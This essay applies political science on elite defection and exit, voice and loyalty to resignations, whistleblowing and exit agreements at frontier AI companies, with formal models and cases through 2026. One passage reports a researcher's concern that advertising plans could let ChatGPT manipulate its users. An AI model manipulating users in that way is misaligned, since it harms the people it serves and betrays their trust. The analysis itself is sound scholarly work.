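# What elite defection theory predicts for AI companies

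## What elite defection is and how far an AI company resembles a regime

In political science, elite defection means that a member of a ruling group withdraws support from it. Most research on the subject concerns dictatorships and starts from the fact that rulers need other people to command the troops, collect the taxes and run the ministries. If enough of those people stop, the ruler's orders have no effect. A split among them can therefore endanger a government that has survived years of public anger.

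Étienne de La Boétie, a French writer of the sixteenth century, held that a tyrant has only the power that subjects hand over. The Albert Einstein Institution's *Nonviolent Struggle and the Revolution in East Germany* uses this idea to explain the events of 1989. Svolik (2012), who studied dictatorships from 1946 to 2008, separates two problems that dictators face: controlling the population, and sharing power with the elites who help them rule. Elite defection belongs to the second problem but can make the first one worse. *Elite Defection under Autocracy* (Reuter and Szakonyi, 2019) says that high-level defections can signal weakness, embolden the opposition and sometimes lead to the regime's collapse. The University of Oslo's ELITE project, which is gathering data on elites in 28 autocracies that hold multiparty elections, still lists as open questions which kinds of division among elites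 matter and whether the change they bring is democratic.

Since 2018, employees, founders and investors of AI companies have protested, resigned, signed petitions and fought over control of their firms. Elite defection theory was developed from studies of dictatorships, so how useful it is here depends on how closely an AI company resembles one.

### Forms of defection

A member of a ruling group can withdraw support by leaving, openly opposing the leadership, refusing orders or helping its opponents. One person often does several of these. The examples here come from Russia since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and many appear in a Moscow Times opinion article, *Why an Official's Flight to the West Should Worry the Kremlin* (2026). Boris Bondarev, a diplomat at Russia's mission to the United Nations in Geneva, resigned and publicly condemned the government. At least six intelligence and security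 officers defected publicly in the first nine months of the war, including the first ever from the Federal Protective Service. Yevgeny Prigozhin, who ran the mercenary force Wagner, denounced the Defence Ministry's conduct of the war, then marched on Moscow to demand the removal of the military leadership. Refusal is harder to observe. The evidence for insubordination inside the FSB, the domestic security service, comes from an unidentified former officer, and outsiders cannot check it.

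The definition depends on what people do, not why they do it. Denis Butsayev, a deputy environment minister, reportedly fled to the United States in 2026 after just losing the post and reportedly being caught up in a corruption investigation, so the flight may not be evidence of political conviction. Similarly, an AI company loses a researcher who leaves for a better salary just as it loses one who leaves on principle, but outsiders learn much less from the departure for salary.

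"Elite" is also used loosely. Reuter and Szakonyi's data cover 4,291 candidates of Russia's ruling party, far more people than any inner circle would include. A narrower term is "ruling coalition", which means the people whose active support a leader needs to stay in power. Hale and Colton's *Who Defects?* (2017) studies defection by ordinary supporters, using surveys of the same people in 2008, when Russia's dominant party was at its peak, and again after many supporters had deserted it in 2011–12. Its findings may not apply to elites such as ministers.

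### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual vocabulary for this comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which describes two responses to decline in an organisation. Exit means leaving, as when a customer changes brands. Voice means staying and complaining in the hope of improving the organisation. Both can push leaders to do better, but Hirschman expected them to work against each other, because people who have left no longer complain from within. Loyalty, an attachment that makes leaving painful, keeps people in the organisation long enough for voice to develop.

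For four decades East Germany fitted this picture. East Germans who reached West Germany automatically became citizens there and already spoke the language, so exit was unusually attractive. At least 10,000 people emigrated every year, even after the Berlin Wall went up, and the government pushed some of its loudest critics to leave. Organised opposition stayed weak. Then in 1989 Hungary opened its border with the West, and tens of thousands left by that route while growing crowds demonstrated at home. On 7 December the government began talks with the opposition, and they soon agreed on free elections.

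Hirschman (1993) revised the theory in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* because exit and voice had risen together. The state could not stop people from leaving, which showed that its authority was failing and made protest look less dangerous. The departures also provoked people who did not want to leave. Some demonstrators shouted "We want out" and others "We're staying here". Activists in Leipzig later explained that the second slogan could also mean "You won't get rid of us".

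Emigration reinforced protest only up to a limit. The sociologist Steven Pfaff and a co-author compared East German counties and towns and found that protest rose with emigration when emigration was low and fell with it when emigration was high. Once enough people leave, too few remain to protest. Pfaff later built a general account of the revolution on this interaction between emigration and protest in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (2006).

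In *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, Gehlbach (2006) works out exactly when exit weakens voice and when it strengthens it in a simple case. Leaders and members disagree over a policy that divides a total benefit of 1 between them. If the members leave, they get *m* elsewhere and the leaders are left with *r*. Since *m* + *r* is less than 1, both sides can do better if the members stay.

Members who have not organised must accept or reject whatever the leaders offer, and the leaders offer exactly *m*, just enough to keep them. Members who pay a cost *w* to organise can bargain. In the simplest version the two sides split the gain from staying together equally, which gives the members (1 + *m* − *r*)/2. Organising is worth the trouble only if the improvement exceeds its cost:

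*w* < (1 − *m* − *r*)/2

If *m* and *r* are both 0.2, members get 0.2 without organising and 0.5 with it, so they will organise at any cost below 0.3. If members receive much better offers elsewhere, raising *m* to 0.6 while *r* stays at 0.2, they get 0.6 without organising and 0.7 with it, so a cost of 0.1 is enough to stop them from organising. The same cost is enough if *m* stays at 0.2 but the leaders can replace the members easily, which raises *r* to 0.6, because members then get 0.2 without organising and only 0.3 with it.

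The last two cases look identical from outside because nobody protests or leaves, but members get most of what they want in one and very little in the other. Gehlbach concludes that counting exits and protests reveals little unless one also looks at the resulting policy. Many Russian workers in the 1990s were silent despite getting very little, going unpaid for months without striking. The arrears were concentrated among employers who dominated the local labour market and had little to fear from anyone leaving.

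Loyalty looks less benign in the model than in Hirschman's book. If it only makes leaving painful, it lowers *m* and lets the leaders offer less, which Gehlbach calls an exit tax. If it instead makes people feel obliged to fight for change, it lowers the cost of organising, and members may gain. A researcher who stays at an AI company because the rivals seem worse is subject to the exit tax, unless they also press for changes inside.

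The model simplifies by treating members as identical, fully informed and able to coordinate without difficulty, and in equilibrium none of them leaves. Real members differ, so leaders can let the most vocal people go and keep the rest, as East Germany did. Gehlbach finds that leaders always have a reason to suppress voice but only sometimes a reason to block exit.

### Matching the parts

A frontier AI company is one that trains the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded and which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Training these models takes vast computing power, and large sums of money depend on the relatively few people who know how to do it. These people see how a model behaves before its release and what the safety tests show. Most of them also gain from the company's success through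 pay or shares, so warning the public usually goes against their own interest. Their warnings can still be wrong, because someone can know a model well and be a poor judge of what governments or competitors will do.

The table sets the parts of a regime beside those of such a company.

| Part of a regime | Counterpart in an AI company | What the two share |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Chief executive and board | They set the course and distribute money and posts |
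| Ruling coalition | Founders and senior researchers | The leader cannot easily do without them |
| Security forces | Staff who run training | They carry out the orders on which the rest depends |
| Opposition | Rival companies and outside critics | They gain from a split and may take in those who leave |
| Foreign powers | Governments and investors | They can supply or withhold money, permission and protection |

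The resemblance is fairly close in the first two rows, but even there it is imperfect. A board can lawfully dismiss a chief executive, so a company can lose its leader without anything like a revolution.

The comparison in the third row is the loosest. Soldiers who change sides bring their weapons with them, and a leader may fall within days, but engineers who refuse to start a training run can only withhold their work, which delays the run until a colleague starts it. How much they can achieve depends on their replaceability (*r* in Gehlbach's model), which is how quickly and cheaply the company can make up for the loss.

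The opposition row combines rival companies, which want to win the same competition, with critics, some of whom want nobody to win it.

### Where the comparison fails

Defectors face much harsher penalties in Russia than at an AI company. In March 2026 Ilya Remeslo, a lawyer long associated with pro-Kremlin causes, called Vladimir Putin an illegitimate leader and then spent 30 days in a psychiatric hospital. Maxim Kuzminov, a helicopter pilot who had defected, was killed in Spain in 2024. The Moscow Times cites such cases to explain why speaking out is the rarest form of defection in Russia and why many who leave do so quietly. An AI company can dismiss or sue people but cannot imprison them, and resigning is legal.

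An AI researcher who resigns may also get a raise, whereas a Soviet official who defected had to give up his country. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, the law voids most clauses that bar employees from joining a competitor, so a researcher can move to a rival within the same week. English courts enforce such clauses when they are reasonable, so Google DeepMind staff in London may have to wait.

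People who defect from a company lose much less than those who defect from a regime, but the theory does not imply that defection is more common or more powerful in companies. In Gehlbach's terms, a good outside offer raises *m*, which forces the leadership to concede more but also weakens the members' reason to organise. This alone suggests that well-paid researchers will leave, or win concessions quietly, more often than they band together. But if their skills are scarce and the company would suffer badly from their departure, *r* is low and they have more to gain from bargaining collectively. Which effect is larger probably varies between groups of employees, and no one has the numbers needed to work it out from the model.

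Observers also learn less from an exit when the person gives up little by leaving. They can infer strong feeling or great fear when an official gives up a home and a career to flee, but almost nothing when a researcher moves to a better-paid job across town, unless the researcher explains why.

People who leave may have more influence over a company than over a regime. Gehlbach notes that firms are better equipped to respond to exit, and democratic states to voice. A company that loses key staff to a competitor has a commercial reason to find out why, even if its managers don't care about the complaint itself.

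The last and most serious difference is that an AI company has rivals ready to take over its work, which the East German government did not have when it fell. When an AI company weakens, several others can hire its staff and serve its customers, and the competition among frontier AI companies, and among the states behind them, continues.

### The company and the race

Defection can therefore be from a company (its leadership, contracts or safety rules) or from the race, the wider competition that continues when one person or company drops out. A researcher who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic has defected from a company but is still in the race.

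Each person who moved from East to West Germany weakened one side of the Cold War and strengthened the other. Opponents of the communist government welcomed both effects, which makes the distinction between them easy to miss. For someone who objects to the AI race itself, moving from one AI company to a rival may achieve nothing. It could help if the new employer is more careful and grows strong enough to set the standard for the others. It could also do harm, because a stronger rival gives the first company a reason to hurry. The effect depends on how much the companies differ and whether a careful company stays careful when it is ahead.

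Employees can also use voice to try to change either their own company or the race between companies. They are trying to change the company when they ask it to drop a military contract, and the race when they ask all the companies to slow down together or support a law that would bind them all. Such a deliberate slowdown is usually called pacing, and one company can also attempt it alone. If it does and the others carry on as before, its staff have succeeded in changing their employer, but the race slows only by that company's share in it.

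Defection that succeeds in changing a company should lead to a changed decision, a cancelled project or a new chief executive. If it succeeds in changing the race between companies, several competitors should progress more slowly, or make an agreement and keep it.

Nearly all the political science described here studies one government at a time. It applies to what defection can do to a single company, but only after adjusting for the fact that employees can leave legally and have plenty of other jobs to go to. It offers much less guidance on the race between AI companies. The closer historical parallel there would be an arms race between states, in which a minister's resignation in one country does not disarm the other.

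## Why insiders stay and why some leave

Members of a ruling group usually have good reasons to stay in it. *Strategic Uncertainty and Elite Defections in Electoral Autocracies* (del Río, 2022) points out that politicians who defect to the opposition may lose state money, illicit income and a career, and may also face repression. Opposition parties can seldom offer as much, so it is puzzling that anyone leaves. Employees who leave AI companies risk much less, but some would still give up a fortune in shares and a say in how the company develops its models.

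### The choice as an inequality

An insider leaves when

*R* + *V* − *c* > *qS* + *I*

On the left, *R* is the reward available outside the organisation, *V* is the value of acting on conscience and *c* is the penalty for leaving. On the right, *S* is the reward the organisation has promised, *q* is the chance that it delivers, and *I* is the value of the influence the insider expects from staying. *R* minus *c* is roughly what Gehlbach calls *m*, what members get elsewhere. The basic version of Gehlbach's model leaves out *V* and *I* because members in it care only about their share of the benefit. Measuring conscience and influence in money is artificial, but people do give up pay for both, and the amount they would give up is a rough measure of each.

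In this invented example, a researcher has $8 million in shares that vest only if the researcher stays another two years. The shares have a 90% chance of being worth that much, and the researcher would give up $1 million to keep a say in how the company tests its models. A non-profit offers the same salary but no shares, and the researcher would give up $3 million to work there with a clear conscience. A rival AI company offers $8 million in shares, but the researcher values the moral benefit of moving there at only $1 million, because the job is still to build more powerful models. Leaving costs $0.4 million in either case.

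| Situation | Leaving is worth ($ million) | Staying is worth ($ million) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer from the non-profit | 0 + 3 − 0.4 = 2.6 | 0.9 × 8 + 1 = 8.2 | Stay |
| Offer from the rival | 8 + 1 − 0.4 = 8.6 | 0.9 × 8 + 1 = 8.2 | Leave |
| Offer from the non-profit after the share price doubles | 0 + 3 − 0.4 = 2.6 | 0.9 × 16 + 1 = 15.4 | Stay |
| Offer from the non-profit when only $1 million has yet to vest | 0 + 3 − 0.4 = 2.6 | 0.9 × 1 + 1 = 1.9 | Leave |

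The researcher turns down the non-profit and accepts the rival's offer, even though the non-profit job would ease the researcher's conscience three times as much. Share grants therefore tend to steer unhappy staff towards rival companies. In the last row, the researcher has the same worries as in the first but leaves because most of the shares have vested. Someone who knew only the resignation date might wrongly think the researcher had just learned of a new danger.

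An extra million dollars also matters less to people who already have several million, and the arithmetic doesn't reflect this. An early employee who has sold $20 million of shares may hardly care about the next $8 million, so a modest objection can be enough to make them leave.

### Evidence from autocracies

Reuter and Szakonyi used their data on Russia's ruling-party candidates to test whether insiders leave when they become less sure of their reward (*q* in the inequality). Defection was more common where the regime shared power with the opposition, restricted access to spoils or lacked formal institutions. Sharing power has this effect because rulers placate their opponents with posts that loyal members had hoped for, which annoys those members. An AI company that pays lavishly to bring in stars may have a similar problem with its existing staff.

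Candidates with a personal following or business connections were the most likely to defect. They could pursue their political goals without the party, so *R* was high for them. The finding is an association, and people who build a business or a following may also be more ambitious or stubborn than their colleagues, which could explain some of it. The study covers one country, and a candidate for a regional seat has much less to lose than a minister.

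del Río's data cover a higher rank and more countries: 15,013 legislative deputies and ministers in 12 electoral autocracies, which are dictatorships that hold multiparty elections. Earlier research had mostly recorded whether a prominent defection took place, which gives one departure the same weight as fifty. del Río looked at how many people defected. Defections were more numerous in regimes that had weak party mechanisms and depended on many factions. They also rose during economic downturns and when the government's control of the mass media declined.

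A downturn can encourage defection in two ways, which are hard to separate. It leaves the ruler with less to hand out, which lowers *S*, and it angers voters, which improves a defector's prospects and so raises *R*. *Should I stay, or should I go?* (del Río Rodríguez 2020), the doctoral thesis that preceded the article, stresses the ruler's loss of resources and finds that regimes with few economic resources see more defections. *Economic Performance and Elite Defection from Hegemonic Parties* (Reuter and Gandhi 2011) examined 227 elections under dominant ruling parties and also linked defection to poor economic performance. Recessions do not happen at random, so none of these studies can rule out that bad government caused both the recession and the departures.

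The thesis also finds that politicians tended to defect when a legislative term was nearly over and they did not expect the media to harass them. Their rank, knowledge and connections affected the decision too, much as a personal following did in Russia.

del Río also draws attention to something that the inequality hides. Politicians do not know how many of their colleagues or how many voters privately share their discontent, and the gain from defecting depends heavily on both. *R* and *V* are therefore guesses about other people. Someone who would gain a good deal by leaving in company may gain nothing by leaving alone, and two regimes with equally unhappy elites can have very different numbers of defectors.

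### Shares, lock-ups and visas

In a dictatorship, *q* depends largely on the ruler's favour. An AI employee's shares come with a contract that a court can enforce, so *q* depends mainly on the share price and on staying long enough for the shares to vest. Such contracts are formal institutions in Reuter and Szakonyi's sense, and their findings suggest that the contracts should reduce defection. But OpenAI at one time made keeping vested shares conditional on a promise not to criticise the company, although Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who refused to sign when he left in 2024, kept his shares.

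A rising share price gives employees more reason to wait for their unvested shares, but it also makes those with vested shares freer to leave. It should therefore do more to keep recent recruits, who have years of vesting ahead, than early employees, who often have the most authority inside the company. Private companies can change these incentives by letting staff sell shares. In October 2025, CNBC reported, current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation. A sale like this reassures those who stay that their shares are worth real money, which raises *q*, but it also gives the sellers enough cash to leave.

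An initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares on a public market, lets staff sell their shares on a much larger scale. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing for IPOs when Fortune (2026) covered a resignation from Anthropic in September 2026. Anthropic had filed confidentially in June and was reportedly aiming to list as early as mid-October.

After a company goes public, a lock-up agreement commonly stops employees from selling their shares for several months. Employees whose shares have vested can still resign during the lock-up and sell when it ends, but until then they have a reason to avoid harming the share price. Lock-ups should therefore discourage public criticism more than they discourage leaving, and some people who leave quietly may speak up once they have sold. If del Río Rodríguez's finding about legislative terms carries over to companies, departures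 should also cluster after vesting dates and after lock-ups end. Anyone with the resignation dates and the terms of the share grants could check this.

The best-known researchers can easily get jobs at rivals, which raises *R*, and in the table above the rival's offer was the one that tempted the researcher away. Work visas also favor a move to a rival. A foreigner in the United States on an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled workers, generally has 60 days after a job ends to find another employer to sponsor them, change status or leave the country. A large AI company can easily handle the paperwork. A newly founded campaign group may not be able to, and a person who wants to spend a year writing about AI has no employer to sponsor them. For an employee on this visa, *c* is small when moving to a rival and very large when leaving the industry.

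Together, these conditions imply that few people will leave while rewards are rising and secure, and that those who do will mostly have independent standing, such as a public reputation, a business of their own or a secure post elsewhere.

### Six departures and eight interviews

Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in May 2023, fits the second prediction very well. He was 75, did not need another job, and had won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. He resigned so that he could speak freely about risk (Fortune, 2026). Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, also had a reputation that did not depend on the company. He resigned in May 2024 amid disputes over how much priority safety should have, and soon started his own company. He had probably also lost influence. Six months earlier, the board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days,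 and Sutskever had lost his board seat as a result.

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems with Sutskever, resigned the same week and publicly criticised the company for putting products ahead of safety. By the end of the month Leike was working at Anthropic. Leike had objected as openly as any of the six, but did not have to give up frontier research.

The two departures of February 2026 are harder to explain. Mrinank Sharma, who ran a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February with a letter warning that the world was in peril. He planned to study poetry and not to join another AI company. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI two days later with an essay in The New York Times. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that Hitzig objected mainly to the company's advertising plans and to how they could enable ChatGPT to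 manipulate its users. Hitzig is an economist and published poet who held a fellowship at Harvard, and so had other career options. Sharma was well regarded in the field but far less famous than Hinton, and poetry pays little. Unless Sharma had already made enough from the company's shares, which is possible, only a large *V* can explain the decision.

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026. He had led the drafting of its preparedness framework, the rules by which the company tests models for severe risks, and had been responsible for the safety reports on twelve major model releases. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) summarises his essay for The Atlantic, in which he wrote that the company was sprinting from one launch to the next without enough care, and should learn from the way nuclear plants guard against a single human mistake.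 OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving the monitoring of its models.

Three of the six people resigned in 2026, when both companies were heading for a stock market listing and their staff had more to lose by leaving than ever before. This is only slight evidence against the first prediction, which was that few people would leave, because six departures in three and a half years is still a small number.

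New York Magazine's October 2026 interviews with eight people who had worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind give fuller evidence on motives. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, from the Chinese newsletter 不懂经 (2026), describes the interviews in detail. The eight left in different years and for different reasons, including fear of losing control of the technology, opposition to military work, and a belief that research on unemployment would go better outside a company. They had known about the dangers before they joined, and some had joined because of them, but they came to trust the companies and the people running them less.

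In the inequality, this is mostly a fall in *I*. Kokotajlo recalled that OpenAI's leaders listened carefully to everyone's concerns, said they agreed and then did nothing. People who hear that answer several times will lower their estimate of what they can achieve by staying. This can happen even while their pay rises, so a theory built around spoils would not account for it.

The interviews also show what *c* consists of when leaving carries no threat of prison. One researcher told Kokotajlo that he was nobody now and asked who would protect him. People who leave lose access to computing power, inside information and colleagues, and may learn about new models later than their former coworkers. Another of the eight described staying at a laboratory as a way of coping with powerlessness, because it at least lets a person watch the next model being trained. Watching changes nothing, but an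 employee can easily mistake it for influence from the inside (*I*).

Not all of the eight stopped working on AI. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, left in 2024 and later founded AVERI, an organisation that aims to audit AI companies from outside. Leaving also brings a kind of influence for someone with that plan, and *V* has to include it.

### Publicity and the missing base rate

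All of these people are known because they spoke in public, so they are a poor sample. Nikitas (2026), in *Ο 27χρονος Τζέικομπ Κόξον που εγκατέλειψε την Anthropic πετώντας «βόμβες»*, an article for HuffPost Greece, lists ten researchers who resigned and gave warnings. Such a list leaves out everyone who resigned silently or was equally worried but stayed, so it cannot show whether worried people are more likely to leave.

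This problem affects the prediction about independent standing most. Journalists are more likely to write about a resignation when the person is famous, so people with independent standing would be overrepresented in reported departures even if standing had no effect on who left. Fortune judged that the departure of Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher, in September 2026 caused more of a stir than Hinton's resignation or Sutskever's. A researcher with no public reputation can therefore attract enormous attention, but a journalist's list will still miss most of the unknown researchers who leave without attracting any.

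A fair test requires knowing how many people leave in an ordinary year. CNN Business' *AI researchers are sounding the alarm on their way out the door* (2026) compared the public resignations of that February with Silicon Valley's usual high turnover. In the venture capital firm SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2025), 80% of the people whom Anthropic had hired at least two years before were still there at the end of their second year, as were 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. At those rates, 20% of Anthropic's hires and 33% of OpenAI's left within two years, nearly all without issuing a public warning.

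These figures give the first prediction only weak support. Anthropic's shares were rising quickly and it kept more of its staff than Meta did, but Google DeepMind also kept more than Meta, and its employees hold shares in Google's parent company, so they gain much less from their own laboratory's success. OpenAI's value was also rising fast, yet it kept barely more of its staff than Meta. The figures also predate the flotation plans of 2026. A stronger test would follow the same employees as their rewards changed, and compare those whose shares had mostly not yet vested with colleagues doing similar work whose shares had already vested.

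SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Anthropic was smaller and hiring fast, which could explain much of the gap. Many engineers may also have moved because they thought Anthropic was the more responsible company, a motive that a theory of spoils doesn't account for.

### The argument for staying

One reason insiders stay is the belief that powerful AI is coming whatever any one person does, so it had better come from the most careful company. A company at the front can study the most capable models, set an example to its competitors and speak to governments with authority. On this view, a worried researcher who resigns hands the job to someone less worried. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems act as people intend (alignment research), was still working there when he said in September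 2026 that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%.

A theory of spoils would treat such fear as a reason to leave, and a small change to the inequality explains why it may not be. Let *d* stand for how dangerous the insider thinks AI is, and suppose that conscience and influence both matter more as the danger grows, so that *V* = *ad* and *I* = *bd*. The insider then leaves when

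(*a* − *b*)*d* > *qS* + *c* − *R*

The right-hand side is positive for anyone who would lose money by leaving. If such a person thinks a careful insider does at least as much good as someone who leaves on principle (*b* is at least as large as *a*), the left-hand side can't be positive, and no amount of alarm will make them leave. In the invented example, *a* is 3 and *b* is 1 when the danger is set at 1, and the researcher accepts the non-profit's offer only if *d* rises above 3.8. If the researcher came to trust the company so much that *b* rose to 4, more danger would strengthen the case for staying.

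The same formula fits what the eight former employees described. They joined when *b* was high, partly because of the danger. After they lost trust in the leadership, *b* fell and the same danger became a reason to leave.

Some insiders clearly have influence. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported that a small group of elite researchers was challenging executives at OpenAI and other leading companies, shaping policy and complicating negotiations with the US government. Any deal the companies made would need those researchers' consent. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) gives a milder example: Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, publicly wondered whether things were moving too fast but did not resign. For people this senior, *I* may well be larger than anything they could achieve from outside, but an engineer three levels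 below them cannot assume the same.

Kokotajlo counters the argument for staying by saying that it creates a moral debt. He had often heard people at the companies say they would gather power and credibility first and use them later to do good, for instance by pushing for sound regulation. But they gather that power by building technology they consider dangerous, so they do harm before they do the good they planned. As long as a competitor is close behind, they always have a reason to delay that good further.

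Another objection is that staff at every company can reason this way. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, describes the industry as a chain in which people founded xAI to stop Anthropic from winning, Anthropic to stop OpenAI, and OpenAI to stop DeepMind. Jeff Wu, who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic before leaving frontier AI development, told New York Magazine that Anthropic needed a story in which its competitors were evil. If each group of founders adds another competitor to make the race safer, the race gets faster. One of these companies may be the most careful, but an employee's confidence in their employer is weak evidence of that when people at rival companies are just as confident in theirs.

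Whether the claim about replacement justifies staying depends partly on how scarce the researcher's skills are. A researcher whom the company could replace within a week, but only with someone less concerned about safety, has a fair case for staying, provided that their concern ever affects a decision. Curi traces the influence of elite researchers to the companies' need for highly specialised people, and that need gives them power only because they could leave. If executives became certain that a researcher with scarce skills would never resign, they would have much less reason to listen, and the *I* that justified staying would shrink.

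Pay makes all of this harder to judge honestly, because someone with $8 million still to vest has a strong motive to overestimate *I*. One safeguard is to decide in advance which broken promise or ignored warning would make resignation the right choice, and to tell a colleague who will remember.

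## The cost of speaking out and what insider testimony can achieve

Outsiders learn from a resignation that someone was unhappy, but they rarely learn what that person knew. Testimony can supply that knowledge. An insider reveals something that outsiders could not see and is harmed for doing so. Outsiders believe the testimony partly because giving it harmed the insider, and a court, regulator or journalist then has something to act on. This can fail at any point. The insider may have seen too little or may keep quiet, outsiders may not believe them, and those who do may have no power to act.

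### Why the price matters

A costly signal is an act that persuades because it would be too expensive for someone who did not mean it. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a company is hiding a serious danger. Let *h* be the probability that an insider speaks up if the danger is real, and *l* the probability that an insider makes the same accusation when there is no danger, out of error or resentment. After hearing the accusation, the outsider should put the chance of a real danger at

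0.1*h* / (0.1*h* + 0.9*l*)

If complaining carries no penalty, *h* might be 0.8 and *l* 0.4, and an accusation raises the chance that the danger exists from 10% to only 18%. If speaking up ends a career, *h* might fall to 0.2 and *l* to 0.01, and an accusation raises that chance to 69%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real trade-off. The penalty makes each accusation far more believable, but in this example it also silences insiders in 80% of the cases where the danger exists.

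Serious consequences for speaking out deter people who don't believe their own accusations, but not people who are sincere and mistaken. If honest mistakes kept *l* at 0.05 in the second case, the accusation would raise the chance to only 31%.

An authentic internal document can persuade people without anyone suffering for its release. A company cannot easily disown its own memo, even if the leaker stays anonymous or bears a grudge.

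### Who exposes corporate fraud

The best evidence on what happens to insiders who speak out comes from corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009; published in the Journal of Finance in 2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed in the United States between 1996 and 2004. They kept only cases against domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets and dropped weak claims, such as those that courts had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. That left 216 alleged frauds, including Enron and WorldCom. They read about 800 news articles on each to identify who first exposed it.

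Managers or directors revealed 64 of the frauds themselves. Employees exposed 17% of the other 152, more than any other group. Auditors found 10.5%, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found about 7%. The true share for employees may be higher, because some frauds that journalists seem to have found may have come from secret insider tips.

Of the employees whose names became known, 82% said that their company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their job. The paper's percentages imply that this was 14 of 17 people, so the rate is high but imprecise. Many others hid their identity, though the paper gives their share as 45% in one place and 37% in another. All of these people had decided that speaking was worth the risk, and those who kept quiet may have expected worse treatment.

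Money made a large difference. Under the False Claims Act, a person who reports fraud against the US government can receive 15 to 30% of what the government recovers. Health care companies bill the government heavily, and employees exposed 41% of the frauds there, compared with 14% in other industries. This difference remained when Dyck and colleagues controlled for regulation and the number of management layers in companies. Three employees whose cases had settled received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. Such sums do not seem to have attracted more false accusations, since weak lawsuits were less common in health care than elsewhere. The government pays only if it recovers money, so the reward mostly appeals to people who have proof.

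Legal protection for whistleblowers' jobs had no such effect. After Congress introduced it for employees of listed companies in 2002, the share of exposed frauds that employees brought to light fell from 18% to 13%. Auditors became much more active in the same period, which would lower everyone else's share, and the study covers only about two years of the new law. But Dyck and colleagues also suggest that keeping a job helps a whistleblower little if their colleagues shun them, and not at all if the company collapses.

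An employee of an AI company could seek a reward from the SEC for showing that the company had deceived investors. No comparable reward exists for showing that a model is dangerous, because there is usually no stolen money to recover and share with the employee.

### Tobacco and Facebook

In the American tobacco industry, internal documents became public before the witness came forward. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm working for the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, secretly copied thousands of pages of the company's files. The New York Times reported on them in May 1994. In a 1963 memo, the company's general counsel had written that nicotine was addictive. Three weeks before the story appeared, the heads of seven tobacco companies had told Congress under oath that they believed it was not.

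Jeffrey Wigand was Brown & Williamson's head of research until the company fired him in 1993. In 1995 he told the CBS programme 60 Minutes that the company knew nicotine was addictive and used chemicals to strengthen its effect. Because Wigand had signed a confidentiality agreement, CBS feared a lawsuit and held the interview back. It aired in February 1996, after The Wall Street Journal had published sworn testimony he gave in Mississippi's lawsuit against the industry. By then Wigand was a schoolteacher on about a tenth of his old salary. Brown & Williamson sued him and circulated a 500-page dossier about his past, but The Wall Street Journal checked it and found little evidence for many of the serious charges.

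Mississippi filed its lawsuit in May 1994, before Wigand testified, so his testimony did not cause it. He explained under oath how the company worked, which the papers alone could not do. In 1998 the four largest manufacturers agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to accept limits on their marketing. The papers, the witness and the number of states suing all contributed, and nobody can say how much each mattered. Because the states had sued the main competitors together, the settlement changed the behaviour of an industry, not just one company.

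Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, suffered much less for speaking out. She copied tens of thousands of pages of internal research and discussion before leaving in 2021, and later said that cryptocurrency investments had made her financially secure. The Wall Street Journal began publishing stories based on the papers on 13 September. One described company research in which about a third of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they were already unhappy with their bodies. On 27 September Facebook suspended its plan for a children's version of Instagram. State attorneys general had opposed the plan for months, so the papers were not the only pressure on the company. Haugen's personal story cannot have contributed, because she did not reveal her name until 3 October.

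Two days later, Haugen told a Senate subcommittee that Facebook put profit before safety, and called for a dedicated regulator. Facebook answered that she had worked there for less than two years, managed nobody and had never attended a decision meeting with top executives. That was a fair reason to doubt her account of the executives' motives, but it had no bearing on what the company's researchers had written. Facebook had to answer the research separately, arguing that journalists had misread it and that some of the samples were small. In 2023 dozens of states sued Facebook's parent company, Meta, over harm to young users, and relied heavily on internal research. Proposals for new laws did less well. The Senate passed a children's online safety bill in 2024, but the House let it lapse.

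### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose their vested shares. The agreement also forbade signers to mention that it existed, so outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was silent because they were content or because they had signed.

Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) values the shares he risked at nearly $2 million, and Kokotajlo said they made up about 85% of his family's wealth. He expected to lose them, which made his refusal a very costly signal.

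The day after the report, Sam Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. Vox then published company documents, some signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' shares. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel vested shares and released most of them from the promise.

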